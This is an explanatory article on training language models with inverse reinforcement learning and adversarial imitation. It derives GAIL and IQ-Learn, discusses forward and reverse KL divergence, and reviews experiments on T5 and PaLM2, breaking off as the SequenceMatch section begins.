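# Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation as ways to train language models

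## Next-token prediction as imitation, and the alternative of inferring a reward

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across a very large body of human text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they do the same on a smaller set of example answers. Both stages are forms of imitation, because they train the model toward reproducing text that people wrote. Developers often then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, each answer receives a reward (a number for how good it is), and training makes the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely.

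Imitation learning is older than language models and was long applied mostly to robots and vehicles. Its simplest method copies what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. Adversarial imitation trains a second model to tell the demonstrations from the copies and uses that model's output as the reward. Since 2023, several groups have applied these methods to text. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) reports better generated text and better arithmetic than with next-token training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) reports equal or better task performance with more varied output. The change could matter for safety as well as quality, because a method that scores whole sequences may reward a model for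 what its words lead to later, which next-token pretraining does not do.

### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes any agent that acts step by step as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows an action, a reward, and a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines these parts for a language model. The state is the text so far, including the prompt. The action is the next token, which is appended to the text to form the next state. The process stops at an end marker or a length limit. For example, if the state is "The color of the sky" and the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for choosing actions) picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". If it then picks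 "blue", the text is complete. A discount factor of 1 gives a correct answer of 300,000 tokens the same value as a correct answer of 300, while a lower factor gives the shorter answer more value.

A language model's transition rule is certain and known in advance, whereas a robot has to learn by trial how its motors affect the world. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) concludes from this that imitation methods that need the learner to act are available for language too, because a developer who has only a fixed file of example answers can still let the model write as many texts as the computing budget allows. The transition rule is known only while the model writes alone. Once a user or a software tool replies in the middle of the text, the next state also depends on that reply. The developer still lacks a reward, since nobody has a formula for a good paragraph,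 and has to rely on the demonstrations instead.

### Maximum likelihood, with the true text always supplied

Next-token prediction looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimizes the loss

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}} \sum_i \log \pi(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a text $x$ from the data and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Each token adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it: about 0.7 if the model gave the true token one chance in two, about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The name for this is maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), because the logarithms for one text add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole text.

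If the state $s$ is the text so far and the action $a$ is the next token, the loss is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over recorded state-action pairs. This is the loss of behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to imitate the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. An early example is ALVINN, a 1988 driving system that Pomerleau trained to mimic human driving. Sun and van der Schaar classify both pretraining and SFT as behavior cloning.

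During this training, the model receives the true preceding text at each position, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose the data contain "The color of the sky is blue" and the model gives "was" a probability of 60% after "sky". It incurs a penalty, then predicts the next token after "The color of the sky is", not after "The color of the sky was". This practice is called teacher forcing, and Wulfmeier and colleagues credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989). It makes training fast, because all the prefixes are known beforehand and a developer can process every position of a text at once. But it also means that the model isn't trained to continue its own output, which it has to do in use.

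### How small errors compound

Suppose that a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time and that one wrong token permanently spoils a text. A 200-token text is then free of error with probability $0.99^{200}$, about 13%, and a 1,000-token text with probability of about 0.004%. Cundy and Ermon use a toy chain of this kind to argue that likelihood is a poor guide to the quality of generated text. The loss grows only in proportion to length, here by about 0.01 per token, while the chance of an error-free text shrinks exponentially. This contrast is partly a matter of scale, because the loss in the toy chain is minus the logarithm of that chance. Their more fundamental point is that the loss averages only over texts from the data, so training hardly constrains what the model does once a text has departed from them.

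The 13% assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from them, and neither assumption holds well for language. Errors can cluster in difficult passages. A writer who has put down an odd word can usually still finish the sentence sensibly, and Sun and van der Schaar list self-correction among the behaviors that reinforcement learning brought out in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Prose also seldom has a single right next token, so it is unclear what the 1% would count. The figure illustrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often real models fail. The mechanism does have visible symptoms. Cundy and Ermon mention that models, chiefly smaller ones and those sampled at low temperature (a setting that favors the most probable tokens), can repeat a phrase endlessly or drift into gibberish.

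Ross and colleagues (2011) also proved a formal result, restated by Sun and van der Schaar, about how mistakes accumulate. Suppose a policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's states and acts for $T$ steps. For behavior cloning, the best general guarantee allows the expected number of mistakes to grow as $T^2\epsilon$. If the policy instead trains on states its own actions led to, with the demonstrator's correct action supplied in each, the guarantee improves to $T\epsilon$. For 200 tokens and an error rate of 1%, these bounds are 400 mistakes and 2 mistakes, up to a constant factor. The first guarantees nothing, since 200 tokens can contain at most 200 mistakes. But these are worst cases, and cloning does far better under some conditions. The better bound also requires someone to say how the demonstrator would have continued a text that the model has already botched, and a dataset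 of finished human texts doesn't include such continuations. The methods below try to get some of the benefit of training on the model's own states without needing anyone to supply them.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. A reward is useful for imitation because it ranks whole sequences and applies in states that the demonstrator never visited, so a learner that maximizes total reward must consider where each action leads. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write that compounding error is therefore not an issue for IRL. That seems too strong, because a reward inferred from limited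 demonstrations can itself be wrong in unfamiliar states.

The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy, is that a large set of rewards explains the same behavior. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Nonzero rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. For example, reward A might give 1 for "blue" after "The color of the sky is" and 0 for everything else, while reward B gives 1 for "is", then 0 for "blue" and −1 for any other token in its place. Under either reward, a text that ends in "blue" earns 1 in total and a text that ends in "green" earns 0. Observing an optimal writer therefore cannot distinguish A from B, even though they assign credit to different tokens.

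This is an instance of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along a text the additions cancel except at the two ends, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their theorem to the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies of a task untouched. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough if the aim is only to compute an optimal policy. A reward used to learn what the demonstrator valued, or to assign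 credit to single tokens, must match the true one in more than its optimal policies.

Researchers have narrowed the choice in various ways. Ng and Russell prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is reasonable for driving and hard to imagine for prose. Ho and Ermon observe that imitation can fail outright when no reward in such a restricted class explains the demonstrator well. They themselves build on maximum causal entropy IRL, which comes from Ziebart and colleagues and looks for the reward $r$ that maximizes

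$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + H(\pi)\big).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy ("E" for expert), $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, and $H(\pi)$ is its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The formula favors a reward under which the demonstrations do well in comparison with the best that any policy could achieve. The entropy term leaves the policy as random as the reward permits, and this is useful for text, where people finish the same sentence in many ways. (Ho and Ermon write the formula with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

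### Matching how often each text occurs

Running IRL in this form is expensive. Every trial reward requires a full round of reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it. Ho and Ermon asked what policy comes out at the end and whether one could reach it directly, and their answer uses the occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

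The occupancy measure records how often a policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later steps discounted. For text, the sum over steps has only one nonzero term, because a partial text of a given length can occur at only one step. If a model continues "The color of the sky" with "is" 90% of the time, and then with "blue" 80% of the time, the occupancy of "is" after the prompt is 0.9. The occupancy of "blue" after "is" is 0.9 × 0.8 × $\gamma$, or about 0.71 with a discount factor of 0.99. The measure therefore depends on the policy's earlier choices as well as its choice in the current state. Dividing the occupancy of a state and action by the total for that state gives the probability of the action, so the measure determines the policy in every state the policy reaches.

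Ho and Ermon proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward yields the policy that minimizes

$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}).$$

The function $\psi^*$ measures the gap between the two occupancy measures, and its form depends on which rewards the IRL step penalizes as too extreme. With no such penalty, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The proof treats imitation as a constrained optimization problem, which is to find the most random policy under which every pair of text and next token occurs as often as it does in the demonstrations. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty for violating it, and the inferred reward is the list of these multipliers. IRL computes the multipliers, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under that reward. If only the policy is needed, the occupancy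 measures can be matched in some other way, without computing the reward.

Ho and Ermon note that an exact match is useless in practice. A finite set of demonstrations leaves almost every state and action with a count of zero, so a policy that matched the counts exactly could never do anything absent from the sample. A language model trained this way would recite its examples. Training therefore needs a smoother measure of distance, and the choice of measure matters because the fit is always imperfect. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood and occupancy matching would both recover the demonstrator's policy. They differ only in which errors they tolerate when the fit is imperfect.

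### Two ways to be wrong

A divergence is a number that says how far apart two probability distributions are. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is not symmetric. It is called the forward KL when the data distribution comes first and the policy second, and the reverse KL when the order is switched. If half of the demonstrators complete "The sky today is" with "blue" and half with "gray", while the model writes "blue" 99% of the time and "gray" 1%, the forward KL is about 1.61 and the reverse KL about 0.64. If the demonstrators instead write "blue" 99% of the time and the model splits evenly, the two values swap. The forward KL therefore penalizes a model for leaving out things that people write, and the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for the omitted word approaches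 zero. The reverse KL penalizes it for writing things that people hardly ever write.

Next-token training minimizes the forward KL. Sun shows that this is true of whole answers as well as single tokens, since the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. In his derivation, even a forward KL between occupancy measures gives the SFT loss with more weight on early tokens, because every longer partial text contains them. Training at the "sequence level" therefore matters less than it may seem to. Switching to the reverse KL makes a larger difference. The forward KL is an average over the data and can be computed from a fixed dataset, whereas the reverse KL is an average over what the policy writes, so the model must generate text during training and the loss can reflect where that text goes wrong.

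Sun describes the forward direction as mass-covering and the reverse as mode-seeking, and he expects adversarial methods to suit open-ended tasks, especially those with few demonstrations. He bases this on the formulas rather than experiments. One might equally expect mode-seeking to make output more uniform, but Wulfmeier and colleagues report more diversity. The entropy bonus in their objectives may be one reason. They also use "reverse" for the direction that Sun calls forward.

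### How a discriminator makes the comparison computable

The reverse KL contains the probability of a model-written text under the distribution of human texts, and nobody can look that up. Adversarial training gets around this with a discriminator, a classifier that receives a state and an action and estimates whether they come from the demonstrations or from the policy. The best possible discriminator outputs

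$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

so a well-trained one contains the unknown ratio of the two occupancies. Where the policy produces a pair three times as often as the demonstrators do, $D^*$ is 1/4, and where the two agree it is 1/2. Ho and Ermon chose their penalty on rewards so that the distance $\psi^*$ becomes the score of the best discriminator. That score equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. The result is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL):

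$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\, \log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)\, \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) \Big) - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. This is the version in which $D$ is high on demonstrations, as in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018); Ho and Ermon's own $D$ is high on the policy's output.

The algorithm alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy. In each round, the policy generates sample sequences, and the discriminator takes a training step to better separate them from the demonstrations. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward for each action. This step makes each action more or less likely according to the discounted reward collected from that point to the end of the sequence, and it is kept small so that noise in the gradient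 estimate does not change the policy too much.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the demonstrator's performance at every dataset size, while behavior cloning never exceeded 60% of it. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as reinforcement learning on the true reward. These experiments used small networks to control simulated bodies, so they show that the approach can work, but not whether it works for text.

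The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* adds that GAIL is not fully an IRL method, since it does not recover the reward. The formula for $D^*$ shows why it doesn't. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so its reward is the same everywhere.

### With and without a discriminator

This leads to two families of methods for language models. Adversarial methods keep the discriminator, alternate between training it and training the model, and train on-policy, on text the model has just written. The other family has no discriminator. A given reward with an entropy bonus has exactly one best policy, so a change of variables can express the reward as a function of the model's output scores. A single loss then replaces the adversarial training of two networks. Garg and colleagues worked this out for control tasks in 2021.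 Cundy and Ermon adapted it to text, as did Wulfmeier and colleagues. In the version that Wulfmeier and colleagues prefer, the loss is the usual MLE loss plus a one-step lookahead term, and training can run offline, using only the fixed dataset.

The families differ in what they could teach a model about the effects of its own words. Teacher forcing is consequence-blind because the next prefix always comes from the data, so the model's outputs cannot change the texts on which it is later scored. In GAIL, a token that scores poorly by itself still becomes more likely if it tends to lead the model to write text that the discriminator scores well. The offline methods also take later text into account, but that text comes from sentences a person has already finished. Each objective has to be analyzed separately to determine how much incentive it creates to steer what comes next, and whether that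 incentive could reach beyond the end of the text.

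## Inverse soft Q-learning: maximum likelihood with a look-ahead term

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the method closest to ordinary fine-tuning among those without a discriminator. They add a look-ahead term to the MLE loss that compares the model's scores at one position with its scores at the next. The term comes from inverse soft Q-learning, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) developed in *IQ-Learn* for simulated robots and video games because adversarial imitation was unstable and sensitive to small implementation details. With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL.

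### From a reward and a policy to one set of logits

The derivation starts from Ho and Ermon's matching problem and takes the χ² (chi-squared) divergence as the distance between the two occupancy measures:

$$\min_\pi \; \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\left(\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)} - 1\right)^2 - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\rho_E$ is short for the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and both measures now include a factor of $1-\gamma$, which makes each of them add up to 1. The ratio inside the square is unknown, as it was for GAIL. But for any number $t$, $(t-1)^2$ is the largest value that $r(1-t) - r^2/4$ reaches as $r$ varies. A search over a function $r(s,a)$ can therefore replace the ratio:

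$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_E[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac14 \mathbb{E}_E[r^2] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ over the policy's own text. Apart from the squared term and the weight on entropy, this is the maximum causal entropy formula for IRL, and $r$ is the reward. For a given policy the best $r$ is $2(1 - \rho_\pi/\rho_E)$. It is zero for a token that the policy writes as often as the demonstrators do, negative for one that it writes too often, and never above 2.

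This is a saddle-point problem: the solution is a maximum in the reward and a minimum in the policy.

Garg and colleagues begin by swapping the order of max and min. The expression is concave in the reward and convex in the policy's occupancy measure, so it has a single saddle point and the order makes no difference. With the reward on the outside, what remains inside is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus: for a given $r$, find the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda \log \pi]$. This problem has a known solution. Let $v(s)$ be the highest total that any policy can still collect from state $s$, entropy bonuses included, and let $q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')$ be the total after choosing $a$, where $s'$ is the text with $a$ appended. Then the best policy is

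$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\big((q(s,a) - v(s))/\lambda\big), \qquad v(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\big(q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

A language model already computes its probabilities this way. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. So $q/\lambda$ can be the model's logits.

Next comes the change of variables. Rearranging the definitions gives the reward in terms of the value and the policy:

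$$r(s,a) = v(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s').$$

Garg and colleagues prove that rewards and $q$ functions correspond one-to-one. A search over logits therefore covers all rewards, and each set of logits gives the best policy for its corresponding reward.

One average over the model's own text remains. By the last equation, $r - \lambda \log \pi$ equals $v(s) - \gamma v(s')$, so the inner problem contributes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[v(s) - \gamma v(s')]$. Along any text, the discounted sum of these differences telescopes to the value of the starting state, because each step adds the term that the previous step subtracted, such as $\gamma v(s_1)$. The starting state is the prompt, so the total is the same whatever text follows. We can therefore replace the average over the model's text with an average over demonstrations, which removes the need for sampling. Most of the remaining terms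 then cancel, because $\mathbb{E}_E[r] - \mathbb{E}_E[v(s) - \gamma v(s')]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_E[\lambda \log \pi]$.

Measuring $v$ in units of $\lambda$, dividing by $\lambda$ and absorbing the factor of ¼ into it gives the loss that Wulfmeier and colleagues minimize:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\lambda \big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big],$$

where $v(s)$ is now the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. (They print the χ² step with a minus sign on the square, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The final loss has the right sign and agrees with Garg and colleagues' version.)

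The second term is the ordinary next-token loss, and it is the whole loss when $\lambda = 0$. The bracket in the first term is the implicit reward of the demonstrated token, up to a factor of $\lambda$. Squaring it penalizes large positive or negative rewards, which discourages the model from fitting the demonstrations with a very uneven reward. Since $v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the logit of the demonstrated token, the penalty is zero when that logit equals $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. Wulfmeier and colleagues call this penalty a temporal difference regularizer, after the reinforcement learning methods that train a value estimate to agree with the estimate one step later.

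The offline loss in *IQ-Learn* already had these two parts, a likelihood term and a squared look-ahead term. Wulfmeier and colleagues made the connection to next-token training explicit, so that a developer can start from plain MLE and raise $\lambda$ as far as it helps. $\lambda$ is the same quantity throughout the derivation, but it is the weight of an entropy bonus in the first formula and of the look-ahead penalty in the last.

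### One token with numbers

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model's logits in the current state are (2, 1, 0), and the demonstrator chose the first token. The value of the state is $\log(e^2 + e^1 + e^0)$, about 2.41. The log probability of the chosen token is 2 − 2.41, or about −0.41, so the MLE term is 0.41.

After that token the logits are (3, 0, 0), so the value is $\log(e^3 + 2)$, about 3.09. With $\gamma = 1$ the bracket is 2 − 3.09, or −1.09. Its square is about 1.20, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.12. The total loss for this token is 0.53.

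Training reduces the penalty both by raising the chosen token's logit and by lowering the value of the next state. The MLE term pushes the chosen logit up with a gradient of 0.33, and the penalty adds 0.22. At the next state, the penalty pushes the top logit down with a gradient of 0.20 and the other two down with a gradient of 0.01 each. The MLE loss on the current token does not affect these next-state logits. The downward push is strongest on the most probable token, so it makes the distribution at the next state slightly more even. If the chosen logit had been larger than the value of the next state, the penalty's gradients would have the opposite sign and that distribution would become more peaked.

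Subtracting 1.09 from all three next-state logits also removes the penalty. This lowers the value to 2 but leaves the next-token distribution unchanged, because the distribution depends only on differences between logits. The look-ahead term therefore determines the constant offset of the logits at every position, which MLE leaves free. A pretrained model starts this kind of fine-tuning with arbitrary offsets, and Wulfmeier and colleagues warn that these can be far from the values the loss requires. They considered extra measures to stabilize training at this point but found them unnecessary. They did use a short warm-up with pure MLE, and they set the value of a finished text to zero.

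### Does the method also match the states visited?

Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the advantage of IRL by splitting the divergence between two occupancy measures into a term for the states and a term for the actions in each state. The action term is the MLE loss. They conclude that IRL methods try to match the demonstrator's actions, as MLE does, but "additionally attempt to match the state visitations of the expert". Their example uses the forward KL divergence, though they label it reverse KL.

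The mix-up traces back to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019). That paper uses the same generating function, $-\log$, but puts the demonstrator and the policy in the opposite order, which does give the reverse KL. Wulfmeier and colleagues swapped the arguments but still called the result the reverse KL.

For text, as Sun found, the forward KL between occupancy measures reduces to weighted next-token terms, and three lines are enough to show it. A partial text $s_k$ with $k$ generated tokens has exactly one history, so its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities that led to it. As Cundy and Ermon note, its occupancy is that probability times $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Let $K_j$ be the average next-token divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$ at position $j$, taken over demonstrated prefixes. Then

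$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) &= \sum_k (1-\gamma)\gamma^k \; \mathbb{E}_E\!\left[\log \frac{P_E(s_k)\,\pi_E(a_k \mid s_k)}{P_\pi(s_k)\,\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}\right] \\
&= \sum_k (1-\gamma)\gamma^k \sum_{j \le k} K_j \\
&= \sum_j \gamma^j K_j .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line writes each probability as a product, and the third collects the terms for each position. The result is the next-token loss with a weight of $\gamma^j$ on position $j$. The same algebra shows that the state term equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the action term, which is 99 times at a discount factor of 0.99. Under this divergence, a model that matches next tokens has already matched the states, so the state term adds nothing new to learn. Cundy and Ermon derive the same reweighted MLE loss from their own objective in their appendix.

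The decomposition matters in simulated robotics. Ghasemipour and colleagues built an adversarial method that minimizes this forward KL and compared it with behavior cloning. With four demonstrations, a simulated four-legged body scored about 6,600 under their method and 82 under cloning. A two-legged walker scored about 4,300 and 1,800, respectively. They attribute most of IRL's advantage to matching states, since both methods used the same direction of the KL. A robot can reach the same posture in many ways, so a policy can stray and still return to states that the demonstrator visited. But a partial text records every earlier choice, including the wrong ones, so different sequences of choices never lead to the same state. Their method also trained the policy through interaction with the simulator, while cloning did not. We therefore can't assume that such results carry over to a language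 model trained offline.

### Where a difference could come from

One candidate is the divergence, since the final loss uses χ² instead of KL. The choice of divergence matters because the fit is imperfect, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes its impact as large. For example, *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that the reverse KL between whole trajectories reduces to the mismatch in actions on the states the learner visits, so it can penalize what a model writes after its own mistakes. The offline loss above cannot, because it evaluates the logits only at prefixes that a person wrote.

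Entropy is another candidate. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) writes fine-tuning in general as a forward KL to the data plus a term that keeps the model close to a reference model. For simplicity, it replaces the second term with an entropy bonus over whole answers. This bonus favors more varied text even if the first term is plain maximum likelihood. In IQ-Learn, $\lambda$ is the weight of the entropy bonus.

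For a sufficiently flexible model, however, the pull is weak. Each partial text has only one predecessor, so shifting the logits at every position, as in the example with three tokens, can remove the penalty without conflicts between texts. The only constraint is that the value must be zero at the end of the text. With $\gamma = 1$, the brackets along an answer then add up to the value of the prompt plus the log probability of the whole answer. If the data contain a single answer to each prompt, the value of the prompt can cancel this log probability, and the penalty disappears while the probabilities stay at their MLE values. Suppose instead that the data contain two answers of ten tokens each, which differ from the first token on and occur 90% and 10% of the time. The prompt has only one value, which cannot cancel both log probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best probability for the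 common answer falls from 90% to about 89.6%.

Real networks lack this freedom because the same parameters produce the logits for every prefix. The penalty therefore restricts how their logits may vary along a text, and this may well act as a useful regularizer. But the derivation does not predict the size or direction of that effect, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### Fine-tuning T5 and PaLM2

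Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of PaLM2 Gecko, a small model in Google's PaLM2 family, and of three T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8k (school math word problems), XSUM and TLDR (summarization), and WMT22 (English-to-German translation, with 285 million examples). They measured accuracy on GSM8k and overlap with a reference text on the other tasks, using ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's outputs are less similar to one another.

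On T5 they compared offline IQ-Learn with GAIL, plain MLE and MLE with an entropy bonus, at several strengths and with three random seeds each. They describe the gains in task performance on GSM8k and XSUM as small but notable, and the gain in diversity as more pronounced. The entropy bonus was a poor substitute for IQ-Learn because it sharply reduced the accuracy of MLE on GSM8k, and on XSUM a weight of 0.1 ruined the larger models trained with MLE or GAIL. This control is informative but inexact, since it adds entropy token by token on the demonstrators' prefixes, whereas the bonus in the IRL objective applies to text the policy itself would write.

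The PaLM2 experiments used one value of $\lambda$ per task and varied the sampling temperature. IQ-Learn outperformed MLE on GSM8k, TLDR and WMT22, mainly at low temperatures. At lower accuracy, MLE sometimes gave a better combination of quality and diversity.

On the translation task, which has the most detailed results, the model scored 32.3 BLEU on the test set without the look-ahead term and between 33.7 and 35.7 with $\lambda$ anywhere from 0.05 to 1.0. The value with the best validation score, 0.5, gave 34.6, a gain of 2.3 points. The best test score came at 0.7, but the scores at 0.5 and 0.9 were more than a point lower, so differences of that size are probably noise. Most of the improvement appears at the smallest weight, and increasing the weight twentyfold adds no systematic gain. If looking ahead caused the improvement, one might expect a larger weight to help more, at least at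 first. A mild regularizing effect would explain the pattern at least as well, especially since the MLE baseline was overfitting on this task and needed early stopping.

IQ-Learn also did better in experiments with less data. On small subsets of XSUM, the MLE model's ROUGE score rose and then fell during training, a sign that the model was memorizing its examples. IQ-Learn did not show this decline, and adding an entropy bonus to MLE did not prevent it. On GSM8k, IQ-Learn kept its advantage at all dataset sizes. Wulfmeier and colleagues observe larger gains for small datasets and for long answers, which they connect to compounding error. That explanation fits the long answers, but small datasets also make overfitting more likely, which is a different problem with its own remedies. Further controls are needed to determine whether the gains come from the objective.

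### GAIL on the same tasks

The GAIL runs show why a method without a discriminator is attractive. GAIL needed separate networks for the policy, the discriminator and a value estimate, all initialized from the language model. On T5, training worked only from a checkpoint already trained with MLE, so its text resembled the demonstrations from the start. On PaLM2, Wulfmeier and colleagues found GAIL very hard to stabilize.

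Adversarial training is difficult partly because a language model's own choice of tokens determines when its output ends. Negative discriminator rewards can teach the model to end its answer at once, since each further token lowers the total reward, while positive rewards can teach it to continue to the length limit. Wulfmeier and colleagues chose positive rewards. On XSUM the model then often wrote summaries of the maximum length, and ROUGE scores dropped. Adding the MLE loss back into the policy's training corrected this, and was not needed on GSM8k. The adversarial results on summarization therefore come from a mixture of discriminator-based and next-token imitation.

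### What the recovered reward tracks

IQ-Learn doesn't train a reward model, but a developer can compute a reward from the logits using the formula for $r$. On a simulated hopping robot, Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between this implicit reward and the true one. Language tasks have no true reward, so Wulfmeier and colleagues used the task metrics instead. They had the model answer the validation prompts, summed the implicit reward over each answer, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the metric.

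For this test, Wulfmeier and colleagues used an online version of the method that gives a tenth of the weight to model-generated text. The squared penalty applies to both this text and the demonstrations, while the MLE term applies only to the demonstrations. On TLDR, the reward had a correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. The correlation was 0.43 with BLEU on WMT22 and only 0.17 with accuracy on GSM8k. The same calculation on MLE-trained models gave values between −0.05 and 0.04. They suggest that the correlation is lower on GSM8k because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward accumulates over the whole solution.

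The comparison with MLE unfairly favors IQ-Learn. When $\gamma = 1$, the implicit rewards telescope, and the total for an answer is its log probability plus the value of its prompt. MLE doesn't determine the value of the prompt, so its total includes an arbitrary number for each prompt, which alone can hide a correlation. A fairer baseline, which the comparison omits, would be the log probability of each answer under the MLE model. The 0.64 correlation still shows that the trained model's logits carry information about quality, but not that next-token training fails to produce such information.

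### What sampling costs and what it buys

Offline training is the main practical attraction. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the time for one update and for generating one batch of text, in milliseconds:

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling one batch | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

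On the smallest model, training with the look-ahead term takes 4% longer than MLE. On the two larger models it takes 44% and 31% longer, although the IRL batches also contained more text. Any method that needs fresh samples also adds the time in the last row. Online IQ-Learn on T5-base would take about 640 milliseconds per step if it sampled at every step, more than three times as long as MLE, and GAIL would take almost 900.

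Online IQ-Learn gained little accuracy on GSM8k, though its answers were considerably more diverse. On WMT22, adding the model's own text to the training data barely changed BLEU scores. This is surprising if compounding error is the main weakness of MLE, because training on the model's own text should then be the most direct remedy.

Wulfmeier and colleagues offer an explanation and test it on a toy problem. An agent has to walk along a row of states to a goal, but 10% of the time it makes the wrong move and lands on a side track. When the agent could step back from the side track, online training raised the success rate by more than 11% over offline training. When it could not, the difference was within the margin of error. Ordinary text generation resembles the second case, because a model can only append tokens, not remove them. A model that can write "no, that's wrong" and start again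 can partly recover, which the toy problem leaves out. Cundy and Ermon make full recovery possible by adding a backspace action that deletes the last token.

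## SequenceMatch: training a model to delete its own mistakes

SequenceMatch extends inverse soft Q-learning with text that the model has written itself and an action that deletes the last token. Cundy and Ermon designed it to address compounding error. They attribute this error to next-token training, which uses a divergence that barely constrains the model's behavior after a mistake, and to ordinary text generation, which gives the model no way to undo a mistake.

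### A divergence that counts text outside the data

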